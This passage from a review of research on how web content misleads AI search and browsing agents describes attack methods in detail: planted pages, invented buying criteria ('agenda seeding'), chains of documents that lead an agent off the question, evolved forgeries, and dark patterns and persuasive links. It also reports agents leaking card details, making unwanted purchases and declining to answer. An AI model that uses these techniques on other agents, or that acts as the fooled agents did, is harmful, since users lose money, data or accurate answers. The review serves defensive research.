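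Without a warning, agents checked in only about 2% of exposed runs. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent information about the brand and then opened a new page that wasn't part of the attack. A cautionary prompt raised the rate of checking to 17% for all three versions of the claim, but the share of runs ending in an endorsement still rose from 28.6% for the first version to 38.6% for the third.

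In Bi and colleagues' runs with the cautionary prompt, the agent visibly accepted the brand first and then checked it in only 23 runs, and it dropped the brand in 17 of those. Checking after acceptance therefore seems to work fairly well but hardly ever happens, although 23 runs are too few to be sure. Bi and colleagues instead conclude that verification rarely leads to recovery. An invented brand is also hard to check because honest sites don't mention it. The agent may find nothing that contradicts the claim and has to treat the lack of any mention as a warning.

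There is stronger evidence that a model can correctly reject a false claim and still use it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked models to check a proposed answer in one trial and, in another, to solve the same problem with that answer supplied as outside evidence. On one type of logic problem, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when checking. An agent that can spot a false claim when asked to check it may therefore still repeat it in a report.

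### One bad page among five good ones

A single planted page can mislead an agent even when it appears among real search results. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) added one unreliable page after five real search results. The page appeared only in the agent's first search, so any later searches returned results without it. They ran 300 test cases on 17 models, covering misinformation, biased content, advertising, harmful advice and prompt injection.

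The attack success rate ranged from 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest setup, which searched once and answered, to 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a setup that allowed up to three searches. On average, misinformation was the most damaging type of attack, and prompt injection was one of the least damaging. GPT-5 with search tools never followed an injected instruction, but some of the other content still misled it.

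Extra searches helped when the model used them. GPT-4.1-mini's rate was about 74% whether the researchers allowed it three searches or nine, because it often stopped early. When they forced it to use all its searches, the rate fell to 50% with three and 37% with nine. These results probably overstate the benefit on the open web, where an attacker can also plant pages for the follow-up questions or, as in WARP, edit one page that comes up for many related questions.

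GPT-4.1-mini had the same gap between checking and acting. When Dong and colleagues used it only as a filter, it caught 44% of the unreliable pages, and the attack success rate fell by roughly half. Reminding the agent that some websites might be unreliable had little effect.

### True evidence for the wrong question

A source can be independent, honest and correct and still mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote close variants of benchmark questions, with different answers from the originals. They put true answers to the variants into the search results and asked the original questions. In their example, an agent asked to name the official winner of the Best Picture award finds a correct statement about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake.

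Scores fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across three models and four benchmarks, but the results varied widely. Tongyi DeepResearch fell from 69.3% to 52.0% on the xbench benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, apparently because it sometimes used the neighboring answer as a clue. On xbench, both models saw snippets of the added documents for every question, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini in only two.

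Agreement among the added records lowered accuracy. Tongyi answered 49.5% of questions correctly when ten added records all gave the same neighboring answer, compared with 73.0% when the ten records gave several different answers. The same evidence did more harm when it appeared late in the search than when it appeared early.

Fact-checking can't catch this problem because none of the facts are false. The agent has to compare the evidence with each condition in the question. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to do this, the rate at which it gave the neighboring answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but its accuracy rose by less than two points. A seller could exploit this weakness with an accurate page that matches most of a shopper's request but fails one condition, without inventing a criterion.

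### Why the results differ

SearchGEO and HAE-GEO both tested DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its overall rate was 20.1% in SearchGEO and between 36% and 44% in HAE-GEO. The choice of attacks explains much of this difference, because the SearchGEO average includes three types of attack that almost never worked. In SearchGEO, the rate was 34.1% with three pages that agreed and 61.4% with the citation chain.

The studies also selected their test cases differently. Dong and colleagues kept a case only if the planted page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. This ensured that every attack could work but also raised the rates, especially for weaker models. Most of their results date from September 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. The newest models in the other studies, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in HAE-GEO, are no longer the leading ones either.

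The topic matters because models know more about some topics than others. In SearchGEO, the citation chain succeeded in 65.7% of consumer technology cases but only 18.2% of finance cases. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a program that wrote documents to specification. Even when every document was false, the 12 systems tested still answered many of the easier questions correctly from memory. Memory doesn't offer this protection when the question is about a new product or an obscure shop. In the same experiments, several open-weight agents answered confidently even when their sources showed obvious signs of being untrustworthy.

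Some of the remaining difference between results comes from how the studies defined failure. Bi and colleagues counted a remark as weak as "worth considering" as a failure, and they included only runs where the planted content had reached the agent. Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, which can hide harm because helpful and harmful effects cancel out. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose 9.3 points, but it still gave the neighboring wrong answer 5% of the time.

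## Can a lure change what an agent looks for and how it judges?

What an agent reads shapes its later searches, so a planted page can change what the agent asks next and the standards it uses to judge the answers.

Suppose an agent shopping for boots reads in a buying guide that a boot's "sole fatigue rating" matters more than anything in the manufacturer's specifications. The agent doesn't know the term, so it searches for it. If a seller made the term up, only that seller's pages contain it, so they come first in the results. A planter normally has to guess what the agent will search for and then outrank everyone else who writes about it. Inventing a term avoids both problems because the planter supplies the query and has no competition for it.

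### Agenda seeding

Luo and colleagues call this technique agenda seeding. Their experiment used an offline collection of web pages about 20 real categories of consumer product, such as robot vacuums and portable power stations. For each category, they invented five products and fixed their scores on four ordinary buying criteria. One product led on three of the four and counted as the right answer. The attacker's product ranked third. A language model wrote 18 honest pages per category, including reviews, forum threads, buying guides and news. A sparse version kept only six of these, to imitate a topic that few people write about.

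The agent searched in three rounds. It started with three queries, took notes on the results, and wrote two or three follow-up queries for each later round. It then wrote a short report with a ranking and a top pick. The researchers tested Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 as the agent.

Each attack consisted of three pages on three new domains, written without knowledge of the agent's queries:

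- Plain promotion used a review, a comparison and a forum thread, all claiming that the attacker's product was the best.
- Promotion with an instruction used the same pages, each with a sentence telling AI assistants to put the product first.
- Agenda seeding used a buying guide that agreed with the honest pages about the best product but added a passage about an invented metric. A laboratory report and a technical explainer said that the attacker's product led on this metric by a wide margin.

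The guide never mentioned the attacker's product, and none of the three agenda-seeding pages contained an instruction to the agent. Each cell in the table shows results from 100 runs.

| Planted pages | Attacker's product picked, dense topics | Attacker's product picked, sparse topics | Right product picked, dense topics | Right product picked, sparse topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
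| Plain promotion | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| Promotion with an instruction | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

Agents read at least one of the promotional pages in every run and nearly always cited one, but they still sided with the honest majority.

One of the Kimi-K3 runs on power stations shows how agenda seeding works. The best product was the Wattix Grid, and the attacker's product, the Ampere Flow, led on none of the four criteria. The agent's first searches found the planted guide, which introduced a "Transient Load Stability Index". The guide claimed that most reviews overlook this index and that it determines long-term satisfaction more than spec sheets do. In the second round, the agent searched for the index by name and found the laboratory report. It then ranked the Ampere Flow first.

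### Why a new criterion works better than praise

A little arithmetic shows how an invented criterion can change a ranking. Suppose boot A averages 8 out of 10 on the usual criteria and boot B averages 7. A planted metric gives A a 4 and B a 10. If the agent gives the new metric a weight of w and the usual criteria the rest, the totals are

A: 8(1 − w) + 4w = 8 − 4w

B: 7(1 − w) + 10w = 7 + 3w

Boot B wins if w, the weight on the new criterion, is more than 1/7, or about 14%. An agent that added the new criterion to its four usual ones and weighted all five equally would give it 20%, so Boot B would win.

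In the experiment, honest reviewers' pages outnumbered the planted ones. Those reviewers can contradict a claim that B is more comfortable than A, but not B's score on a metric they have never heard of.

At least 96% of the reports in the agenda-seeding runs mentioned the invented metric, but the models differed in how much weight they gave it. DeepSeek mentioned it in every report but picked the attacker's product in only 2.5% of runs on dense topics and 7.5% on sparse ones. Qwen picked the product in 22.5% of runs on dense topics and 47.5% on sparse ones, and Kimi in 30% of both. All three models largely resisted plain promotion, so a model that discounts advertising may still fail to question a criterion.

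The feedback loop helped the attack but wasn't essential to it. Agents searched for the invented metric in 72% of runs on dense topics and 88% on sparse ones. But in 82% of runs on sparse topics, agents had already found a page about the metric in the first round, through an ordinary query. When Luo and colleagues limited Qwen and DeepSeek to one round on dense topics, the attack's success rate fell from 12.5% to 6.2%. Removing the buying guide also lowered the rate, though by too little to rule out chance. The attack mainly depends on the agent seeing the new criterion, which further searches make more likely.

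### Four defenses and their costs

Luo and colleagues tested four defenses, mainly on Qwen and DeepSeek, with 160 runs per cell.

| Defense | Right pick, no attack | Attacker's pick, agenda seeding | Right pick, agenda seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Detecting instructions | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Dropping off-topic queries | 100% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| Prompting the agent to verify | 86.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% |
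| Tagging single-source ideas | 100% | 15.0% | 78.1% |

The first defense had a model discard any page containing commands aimed at an AI. It removed every page with a planted instruction and no legitimate pages, but it couldn't detect agenda seeding, which involves no such commands. It also increased token use per run by about 69%.

The second compared the embeddings of each follow-up query and the user's question, and dropped the least similar queries. This removed only 39% of the queries about the invented metric, along with 9% of normal ones. A search for a power station's stability index looks relevant to somebody buying one. A stricter threshold would also block useful searches, such as one for a fire hazard that only one reviewer mentions.

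The verification prompt told the agent to cross-check its sources, distrust metrics that only a few or promotional sources reported, and rely only on claims that several independent sources supported. It more than halved the attack's success rate, and with Kimi, which the researchers tested in only 20 runs, the rate fell from 30% to zero. But agents given this prompt often refused to name a top pick, in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs with one. Luo and colleagues count this as a serious loss of usefulness. It may be acceptable where a wrong choice has serious consequences, because when the agents did choose under attack, they were right about 85% of the time, compared with roughly 73% without the prompt.

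The researchers designed the fourth defense, provenance tagging, themselves. If a follow-up query depends on a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the software labels the pages found through that query, and the agent must not let criteria supported only by those pages decide the outcome. This prevented eight of the 32 wrong picks and caused no new ones. But it applied in only 21% of the attacked runs, probably because the agent had often seen the metric on two planted sites before searching for it.

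The researchers then tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense. They replaced the technical explainer with a second buying guide on another domain, so that two sites would mention the metric from the start. Tagging lowered this attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

### A small and simplified web

These rates are a poor guide to how often agenda seeding would succeed on the open web. Each dense topic had only 18 honest pages, so the three planted pages made up a seventh of the pages on that topic, and on sparse topics they made up a third. The search engine ranked pages with the keyword formula BM25, which ignores a site's reputation. Agents read a planted page in at least 99% of runs, which a real planter couldn't count on.

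One language model wrote all the honest pages, and the agent was simpler than commercial research products. Luo and colleagues also turned off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. A model that reasoned for longer might have checked who else uses the index, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers present their results as evidence that the attack is feasible and the defenses can fail.

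Because the products were invented, the models also could not rely on what they knew about real brands. The product categories were real, though, so a model could have noticed that it had never come across a Transient Load Stability Index.

### Redirecting the research plan

Results differ when planted pages must compete with real search results for each part of a plan. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT Researcher, an open-source system that splits a question into subtasks and searches for each one separately. They planted up to five documents that together argued for a false conclusion. Each document used an uncontroversial premise to support one step of the argument and cited the earlier documents as independent findings. In one example, a user asked about the state of commercial nuclear fusion, and the planted documents argued that mainstream magnetic fusion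 had failed and that "sonofusion" was taking over. The agent then made sonofusion one of its subtasks, and searching for it returned more of the planted documents.

The researchers measured the damage by extracting 30 claims from each report and checking which ones matched the planted documents. Their measure, PRISM, is a weighted share:

PRISM = (total weight of matching claims) / (total weight of all claims)

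In PRISM, plain facts have a weight of 4 and claims that frame the whole topic have a weight of 8, with recommendations, comparisons and causal claims in between. If a report has 20 factual claims and 10 framing claims, and the only matches are five framing claims, PRISM is 40/160, or 25%, although only a sixth of the claims match. The researchers chose the weights themselves, but other weightings gave the same trends.

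Across 25 questions, five planted documents produced an average PRISM of 26.4%. PRISM measures how much of a report the attack affected, so it can't be compared with the success rates for agenda seeding. Forecasts of trends were the most affected, at 35.1%, and comparisons of methods the least, at 14.2%. Planted documents made up about half of everything the agent retrieved. Pan and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound because the simulation had no spam filtering or site reputation.

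The researchers' most informative experiment separated the effect of the plan from that of the evidence. They saved the subtask lists from runs with one planted document and runs with five, then repeated the searches for each list with either one or five planted documents available.

| Subtask list taken from a run with | PRISM with one planted document in the searches | PRISM with five |
|---|---|---|
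| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Adding four more planted documents made no difference with the first list, presumably because few of the subtasks led to them. A single planted document did more damage with the second list than five did with the first.

This makes the plan look more important than it did in the agenda-seeding experiment. The plan probably mattered less there because Luo and colleagues' small collection often returned the planted pages for ordinary queries, so the agent could find them without a redirected plan.

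Pan and colleagues also had more success with a defense called Root Query Anchoring, which keeps the agent close to the user's original question by repeating it in the prompt whenever the agent writes new subtasks. On ten of the questions, it cut PRISM from 38.5% to 18.3% and improved the reports' quality scores. The defense that failed against agenda seeding took its name and idea from this one, but it deleted queries with low similarity instead of repeating the question, so its failure doesn't show that repeating the question would fail too. Repeating the question might still fail, because an agent reminded of "Which power station should I buy?" has good reason to look up a power-station metric.

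### Leading an agent away step by step

An attacker can also try to make the agent abandon the question. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sequence of documents. The first document is bait. It matches a query the agent is likely to make and recommends a different search, on an obscure subject that only the attacker has written about. The next documents each recommend another search, and the last one tells the agent what to answer. In one run, a user asked whether two plants were both orchids. A planted page said that one of the names was invalid and told the agent to look for a famous quote by an invented person. After several more searches, the agent gave the attacker's answer.

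The attack succeeded in 23% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. With QwQ-32B on HotpotQA questions, the success rate was 51% with separate documents in sequence but 6% when the researchers merged them into one. An agent that reads one strange page tends to return to the user's question at the next step, and the later documents are meant to prevent this.

The attacker in these tests could see the agent's search queries, which some commercial products display. Without the queries, the attack succeeded against the two reasoning models 23% to 38% of the time, compared with 23% to 57% with them. All four models tested were open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025. The last document in the sequence gives a plain instruction, which newer models are better at ignoring.

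*Breadcrumbing Search Agents* (2026) also starts from the observation that later searches dilute the effect of a single planted page. In the attack Luo and colleagues describe, the attacker adds one entry to the results of every query and coordinates these entries over the whole search, which raises the success rate significantly. The attacker must control a slot in the results, for instance through advertising or a compromised search tool, so someone who can only publish web pages can't carry out this attack.

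### Attacks that improve by trial and error

A person designed the plan for each of these attacks. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a language model develop the plans. Their program keeps up to ten written strategies for forging a document. It tries each strategy on search agents, compares the successful runs with the failed ones, and uses a model to write an improved version. A new version that resembles an old one replaces it only if it works better.

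One early strategy was to create contradictory accounts. Its successor called for several forged documents that all supported the same false fact, a tactic of faked agreement that the program produced on its own. In another case, a later strategy left most of the real data intact and changed only a less noticeable detail. This misled the agent even though it had recognized the pattern of the attack.

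Wang and colleagues tested five models on three sets of factual questions. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used the forged document as evidence, or if it noticed a conflict, couldn't resolve it and refused to answer. The average success rate was between 64% and 75% in the three rounds of evolution. It was still 60% to 65% when the researchers told the agents about the attacker's current strategies.

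Most of these successes were refusals. On average across the paper's models and question sets, the evolved attacks got agents to use forged evidence in 27% of first-round cases and to give up in 48%. An older attack called AuthChain, which adds false signs of authority, got them to use forged evidence in 51% of cases and to give up in 5%. The evolved attacks were therefore better than AuthChain at preventing an answer but worse at planting a false one, so they would be more useful for hiding a fact than for promoting a product.

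Warning the agents about current strategies helped some models much more than others. On HotpotQA, GLM-5.1 answered correctly, uninfluenced by the forgery, in 30% of first-round cases without the warning and 82% with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 11% of cases either way. The researchers inserted the forged document directly among the candidate search results, so these tests don't measure how often an agent would find one on the web.

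### Wasting an agent's time and money

A lure can also do damage without changing the answer, by making the agent do unnecessary work that its operator pays for. Luo and colleagues describe two methods besides the false signs of progress in *LoopTrap*. *OverThink* (2025) plants decoy problems in retrieved text to make a reasoning model spend extra tokens on them. *Breaking Agents* (2025) gets agents to repeat actions or malfunction. Xu and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies the retrieval software, which can order honest documents so that the agent keeps searching until its budget runs out.

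These attacks may be hard to spot in research agents, because such agents are supposed to look further into a subject. *Agent-Fence* (2026), which tested eight kinds of agent against 14 classes of attack, ranked running up the operator's bill as the highest risk. It was the only one of the 34 studies in Luo and colleagues' review to examine attacks on cost or availability.

Defenders can use the same weakness against hostile agents. *AgentSnare* (2026) trains a small language model to delay and divert AI agents that try to break into websites. The training data came from 503 simulated break-in attempts, and the researchers removed any example containing a word such as "honeypot" that could reveal the trap.

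## How do web pages mislead agents that click, fill in forms and buy?

The design of a page can mislead an agent even if every sentence on it is true. A shop might pre-tick the box for express delivery, or cover the checkout with a pop-up that has a large button for accepting an offer and a tiny cross for declining it. An agent that clicks through can spend its user's money on these extras.

### How an agent sees a page

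*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways browsing agents perceive a page. Some take a screenshot, often with numbered boxes around the buttons and fields. Others read the page's code, or the accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers generate for screen readers and similar tools. Many agents combine these. The agent's software puts this and the user's request into a prompt, and the language model replies with an action, such as clicking element 14.

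At each step, agents judge an element by how well it seems to advance the task, so a button marked "Continue" in front of a checkout page looks like a good choice whatever it actually does. Size and color seem to matter less. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) found in *SusBench* that agents almost always chose the right button when the only trick was to make the wrong one look more important. Agents also need to understand a button to fall for it. Ersoy and colleagues altered a subscription pop-up in several ways, such as replacing the text on its buttons with pictures of the same text. The three agents that had previously fallen for the pop-up then completed the task less often, and none of them fell for it more often.

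The way an agent perceives the page affects which tricks work. In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents that saw only screenshots avoided 66% of pop-up ads. When they failed, it was often because the close button was hard to see. Agents that also read the page's code, which lists the close button however faint it is, avoided 93% to 100%. The screenshot-only agents did better on disguised ads, avoiding 84% while the others avoided 45% to 69%. The other agents' software sometimes drew a box around a fake checkout button and left out the small word "Advertisement" above it.

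### DECEPTICON

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested agents on 700 tasks with dark patterns. They saved 100 from real websites and generated the other 600. One language model built each generated site, and another added a dark pattern based on documented examples. An agent then tried the task, and the result was used to make the pattern harder to avoid. Human checkers discarded almost 70% of the generated tasks. Every task could be completed without falling for the trick.

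A dark pattern counted as effective if it produced the unwanted result, even if the agent also completed the task. For example, the pattern worked if the user asked for a bouquet and the agent also bought a vase that the shop had added. The table shows how often each type worked on the generated sites.

| Type | Example | Agents (average of six) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Subscribing is easy but canceling is hard | 94% | 44% |
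| Social proof | A doubtful claim about how many people are viewing an item | 86% | 18% |
| Sneaking | The shop adds an item to the cart | 70% | 55% |
| Urgency | A countdown timer | 69% | 23% |
| Forced action | An account that seems compulsory but isn't | 62% | 34% |
| Misdirection | A question with a double negative | 55% | 23% |

Dark patterns worked on the six agents an average of 71% of the time on generated sites and 66% on real ones, compared with 31% and 33% for people. The figure usually quoted from the paper's abstract, over 70% for agents, is correct for the generated sites, but only GPT-4o exceeded 70% on the real ones. The most resistant agent, which used OpenAI's o3, fell for 60% of the patterns on generated sites and 55% on real ones. On copies of the generated sites without dark patterns, the agents completed almost every task and never produced the unwanted result.

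Cuvin and colleagues found three common errors in the agents' reasoning. Some agents never noticed the trick, some believed it, and others recognized it but still chose wrongly. One agent was asked whether it opposed not allowing a site to share personal data. It worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", but then answered yes even though it didn't want to allow sharing.

The researchers tried two simple defenses on four of the agents. Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agent's instructions reduced the patterns' effectiveness by 12% on average. Having a second model look at each page and point out the deceptive element reduced it by 28.6%. The share of tasks completed rose from 23% to 43% with the first defense and 58% with the second. Both defenses helped most against urgency and social proof. The second model did worse than the added instructions against misdirection,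 probably because misleading text looks much like the rest of the site.

### A different result on live sites

Guo and colleagues found a much smaller gap between agents and people. They wrote a browser extension that added dark patterns to 55 live consumer websites as the pages loaded, and used it for 313 tasks. Of the 29 human participants, 25 thought the patterns came from the websites. People fell for 32.5% of the patterns and the five agents for 32% to 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both people and agents did badly with hidden information, such as a fee that appeared only after a click, and with preselected options.

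People did about equally well in the two studies, but GPT-5 fell for 71% of the patterns on DECEPTICON's generated sites and 32% of those in Guo and colleagues' study. The feedback step that made DECEPTICON's patterns harder can't be the whole explanation, because DECEPTICON's rates were nearly as high on real sites. The studies also used different software to run GPT-5 and different tricks. Agents in Guo and colleagues' study avoided about 93% of fake social proof, which worked on DECEPTICON's agents 86% of the time. In Guo and colleagues' example, it promoted a free trial that the user hadn't asked for, while DECEPTICON's claims about an item's popularity could bear directly on which product to buy. An agent can probably ignore an irrelevant offer more easily than a false reason to prefer one product.

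### Wrong totals and extra items

Some tricks mislead an agent while its task still appears to be on track. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, added seven kinds of trick to 45 tasks in a simulated shop. The table shows the share of runs with an unsafe action, counting only runs that reached the trick. "Warning" means the agent was told only that websites may be untrustworthy. "Rules" means it also had specific instructions, such as to check that the total equals the price plus shipping and taxes, minus any discounts.

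| Trick | GPT-5.1, warning | GPT-5.1, rules | Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 0% | 0% | 62% | 41% |
| Pop-up adapted to the user's request | 2% | 0% | 100% | 89% |
| Link that leads to another page or site | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Item added to the cart | 100% | 11% | 100% | 27% |
| Total inflated by 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

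GPT-5.1 looks robust when tested only on pop-ups. It noticed inflated totals more often when the increase was 50% or 100%, so a smaller overcharge is more likely to go unnoticed.

The rules also made GPT-5.1 less useful. When the shop added items to the cart, the share of purchases the model completed fell from 53% to 9%. Under the rules, it was supposed to stop if something was wrong, but it sometimes removed the item and completed the purchase. Other researchers have tried changing the page before the agent acts (*Before Acting, Change the State*, 2026) or training the agent (*Don't Click That*, 2026).

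### Persuading an agent to click

A site's users can also plant a misleading button or link wherever the site lets them write. In *It's a TRAP!*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues tested this on copies of six popular websites. They wrote 35 texts, each combining one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or scarcity, with one of five techniques for manipulating language models, such as supplying a false chain of reasoning. They paired each text with 18 ordinary tasks, making 630 cases. In one case, the location field of a calendar event contained a claim that the agent had to accept some terms before continuing. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

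| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

Small changes to the interface had large effects. When the same kinds of text appeared in an email with either a button or a link, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude clicked the button 46% of the time and the link 6%. Gemini clicked the button 66% of the time and the link 9%. Location also mattered. On the copy of LinkedIn, where the task was to check a candidate's right to work, three open-weight models followed 52% of attacks in the candidate's "About" section, which the agent had good reason to read closely, but only 4% in an unrelated post.

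Tailoring the wording to the user's task had a similar effect. Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the text so that it mentioned the task, for example by offering access to "the meeting details" instead of "the content". Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task, and from 14 to 35 on a food delivery task. They call these the two most vulnerable tasks, but attacks on them originally succeeded only 3% and 7% of the time, compared with an average of 25% across the benchmark. The proportional gain could be smaller for attacks that already work well.

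The choice of persuasion principle mattered less. Social proof and appeals to consistency each accounted for about 18% of successes, and the least effective principle accounted for 10%. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 74% to 90% of the time, compared with 26% to 54% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, so attackers have reason to practice on the strongest agent available.

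### From a first click to a finished attack

Early tests often counted clicks. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, found that agents clicked on adversarial pop-ups 86% of the time, and that telling them to ignore pop-ups didn't help. But clicking may be only the first step of an attack. WASP, the benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, therefore measures both how often agents start to follow a planted instruction and how often they complete the attacker's task. OpenAI's o1 completed the task far less often than it started to follow the instruction.

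Both rates depend on the quality of the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes two weaknesses in WASP's original attacks. The planted issue had a conspicuous title, "A note from a gentleman thief", and the agent could post the comment its task required without reading the issue. In the stronger version, the right comment depends on the issue's content, so the agent has to read it closely.

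The more useful measure depends on the attack. If the attacker needs the agent to create an access token and send it somewhere, the attack can still fail in many ways after the first click. With a dark pattern, one click may be enough to buy the insurance. Korgul and colleagues count the click because an agent that follows a link to the attacker's site will see whatever the attacker shows it next.

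In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a website for a fictitious refrigerator, with a credit card form, and wrote Reddit posts telling agents to visit the site to fulfill the user's request. Anthropic's Computer Use agent went from the post to the site and gave away private data, such as the user's card number and address, in all ten trials. When the researchers sent it directly to the site's URL, it did not give away private data in any of ten trials.

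Li and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted Reddit. That may be true, but the post also told the agent to complete the request on the other site, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Reddit. The trials also began with the agent already at the post, so they don't show how often the agent would have found it. The simplest posts, which had no pictures and gave hardly any reason to visit the site, worked best.

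In *Mind the Web* (2025), a comment on a city guide claimed that the agent could write a better summary if it joined the attacker's video call. This attack also presents an unrelated action as part of the user's task.

### Newer agents and the software around them

In the newest broad test, *Harness Matters* (November 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues studied the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by preparing the page, prompting the model and carrying out its actions. They tested six open-source harness configurations with seven models, as well as two commercial agents. For each attack, they wrote a harmless task that required the same actions. They excluded cases where the agent resisted the attack but couldn't do the harmless task.

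Deceptive web design, including pop-ups, ads and preselected options, succeeded 22% of the time against Claude Computer Use (running Haiku 4.5) and 26% against Gemini Computer Use (running Gemini 3.7 Flash). Against the open-source agents it succeeded 35% of the time on average, ranging from 23% for the Agent-E harness to 54% for the SeeAct harness. GPT-4o resisted 84% of all attacks in Agent-E but only 43% in Skyvern 2.0, so a model's result in one harness is a poor guide to its result in another.

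Some of the web tasks contained no deceptive text. In one, a page for choosing courses included a credit card field, which an agent might fill in because it looked like part of the form. One version of the Browser Use harness took the unsafe action in 41% of the deceptive-design tasks without deceptive text and 36% of those with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that an ordinary form field doesn't alert a model the way phrases such as "official update download" can.

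Prompt injection has become much harder against some of the newest models. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was seriously vulnerable to repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, an attack on that model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

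Better defenses against injected instructions may not protect agents from dark patterns, which often contain no instruction to detect. In Wu and colleagues' tests, both commercial agents fell for dark patterns more often than for injected instructions.

### Are stronger agents easier to fool?

Ersoy and colleagues concluded that better agents are more vulnerable to dark patterns. They built TrickyArena, four websites with 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on or off, and tested six agents running on GPT-4o. With one pattern switched on, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average.

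| Agent | Fell for the pattern | Completed the task | Completed it without falling for the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 56% | 16% |
| BrowserUse | 69% | 60% | 14% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 46% | 16% |
| VisualWebArena | 31% | 19% | 13% |
| WebArena | 15% | 23% | 18% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 30% | 22% |

The weaker agents often avoided the tricks by accident. The researchers watched recordings of 50 runs in which these agents neither completed the task nor fell for the trick. In most of them, the agent got stuck or failed before it reached the trick.

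Accident doesn't explain everything, because Agent-E completed the most tasks without falling for the pattern. It may have succeeded mainly on easier tasks, but its design may also have helped, as it did in Wu and colleagues' tests. All six agents used the same model, so the table compares harnesses and can't show whether smarter models are easier to fool.

In DECEPTICON, the share of dark patterns that worked rose from 39% to 74% as the Qwen-2.5-VL model grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 38% to 71% when the limit on reasoning tokens increased from 256 to 16,384. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable.

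These figures combine two probabilities:

P(fooled) = P(reaches the trick) × P(falls for it once there)

If a weak agent reaches the trick in 40% of runs and falls for it in 80% of those runs, the trick works in 32% of all runs. A stronger agent might reach it in 95% of runs and fall for it in only 60% of those. The trick would then work in 57% of all runs, even though the agent has better judgment.

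Something like this may have happened in DECEPTICON. With 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini completed 16% of the tasks and fell for 38% of the patterns, so at least 46% of its runs ended with neither result. With 16,384 tokens, nearly every run could have ended with one or the other. If few runs ended with both, then among runs with either result, Gemini fell for the pattern in about 70% with the small budget and 73% with the large one. Most of the increase in how often it fell for patterns could therefore come from runs that got further.

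Longer reasoning can still introduce errors. In one task, Gemini had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to choose a particular one. With a reasoning budget of 256 tokens, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing. With the larger budget, it closed the pop-up but later took the promotion as a sign that the product was good, and chose it. Extra reasoning made no clear difference to o3.

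In other comparisons, stronger models were harder to mislead. GPT-5 completed the most ordinary tasks in Korgul and colleagues' benchmark and was the hardest to attack. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the success rate of deceptive design fell from 47% on GPT-4o to 34% on GPT-5.2, and from 34% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 23% on Claude Opus 4.5. Wu and colleagues check an agent's competence only when an attack fails. This largely keeps incompetence from counting as resistance, but it may make weak agents look somewhat worse than they are. The newer models were no better than the older ones at resisting injected instructions in these harnesses.

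Newer models are therefore probably better at judging deceptive designs, but they also reach more of them. This increase in exposure will level off as agents complete nearly every task, because they will already be reaching nearly every trick. Until then, a better agent may cost its user more in unwanted purchases than a worse one that never gets to the checkout.

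## How common are lures on the live web, and who plants them?

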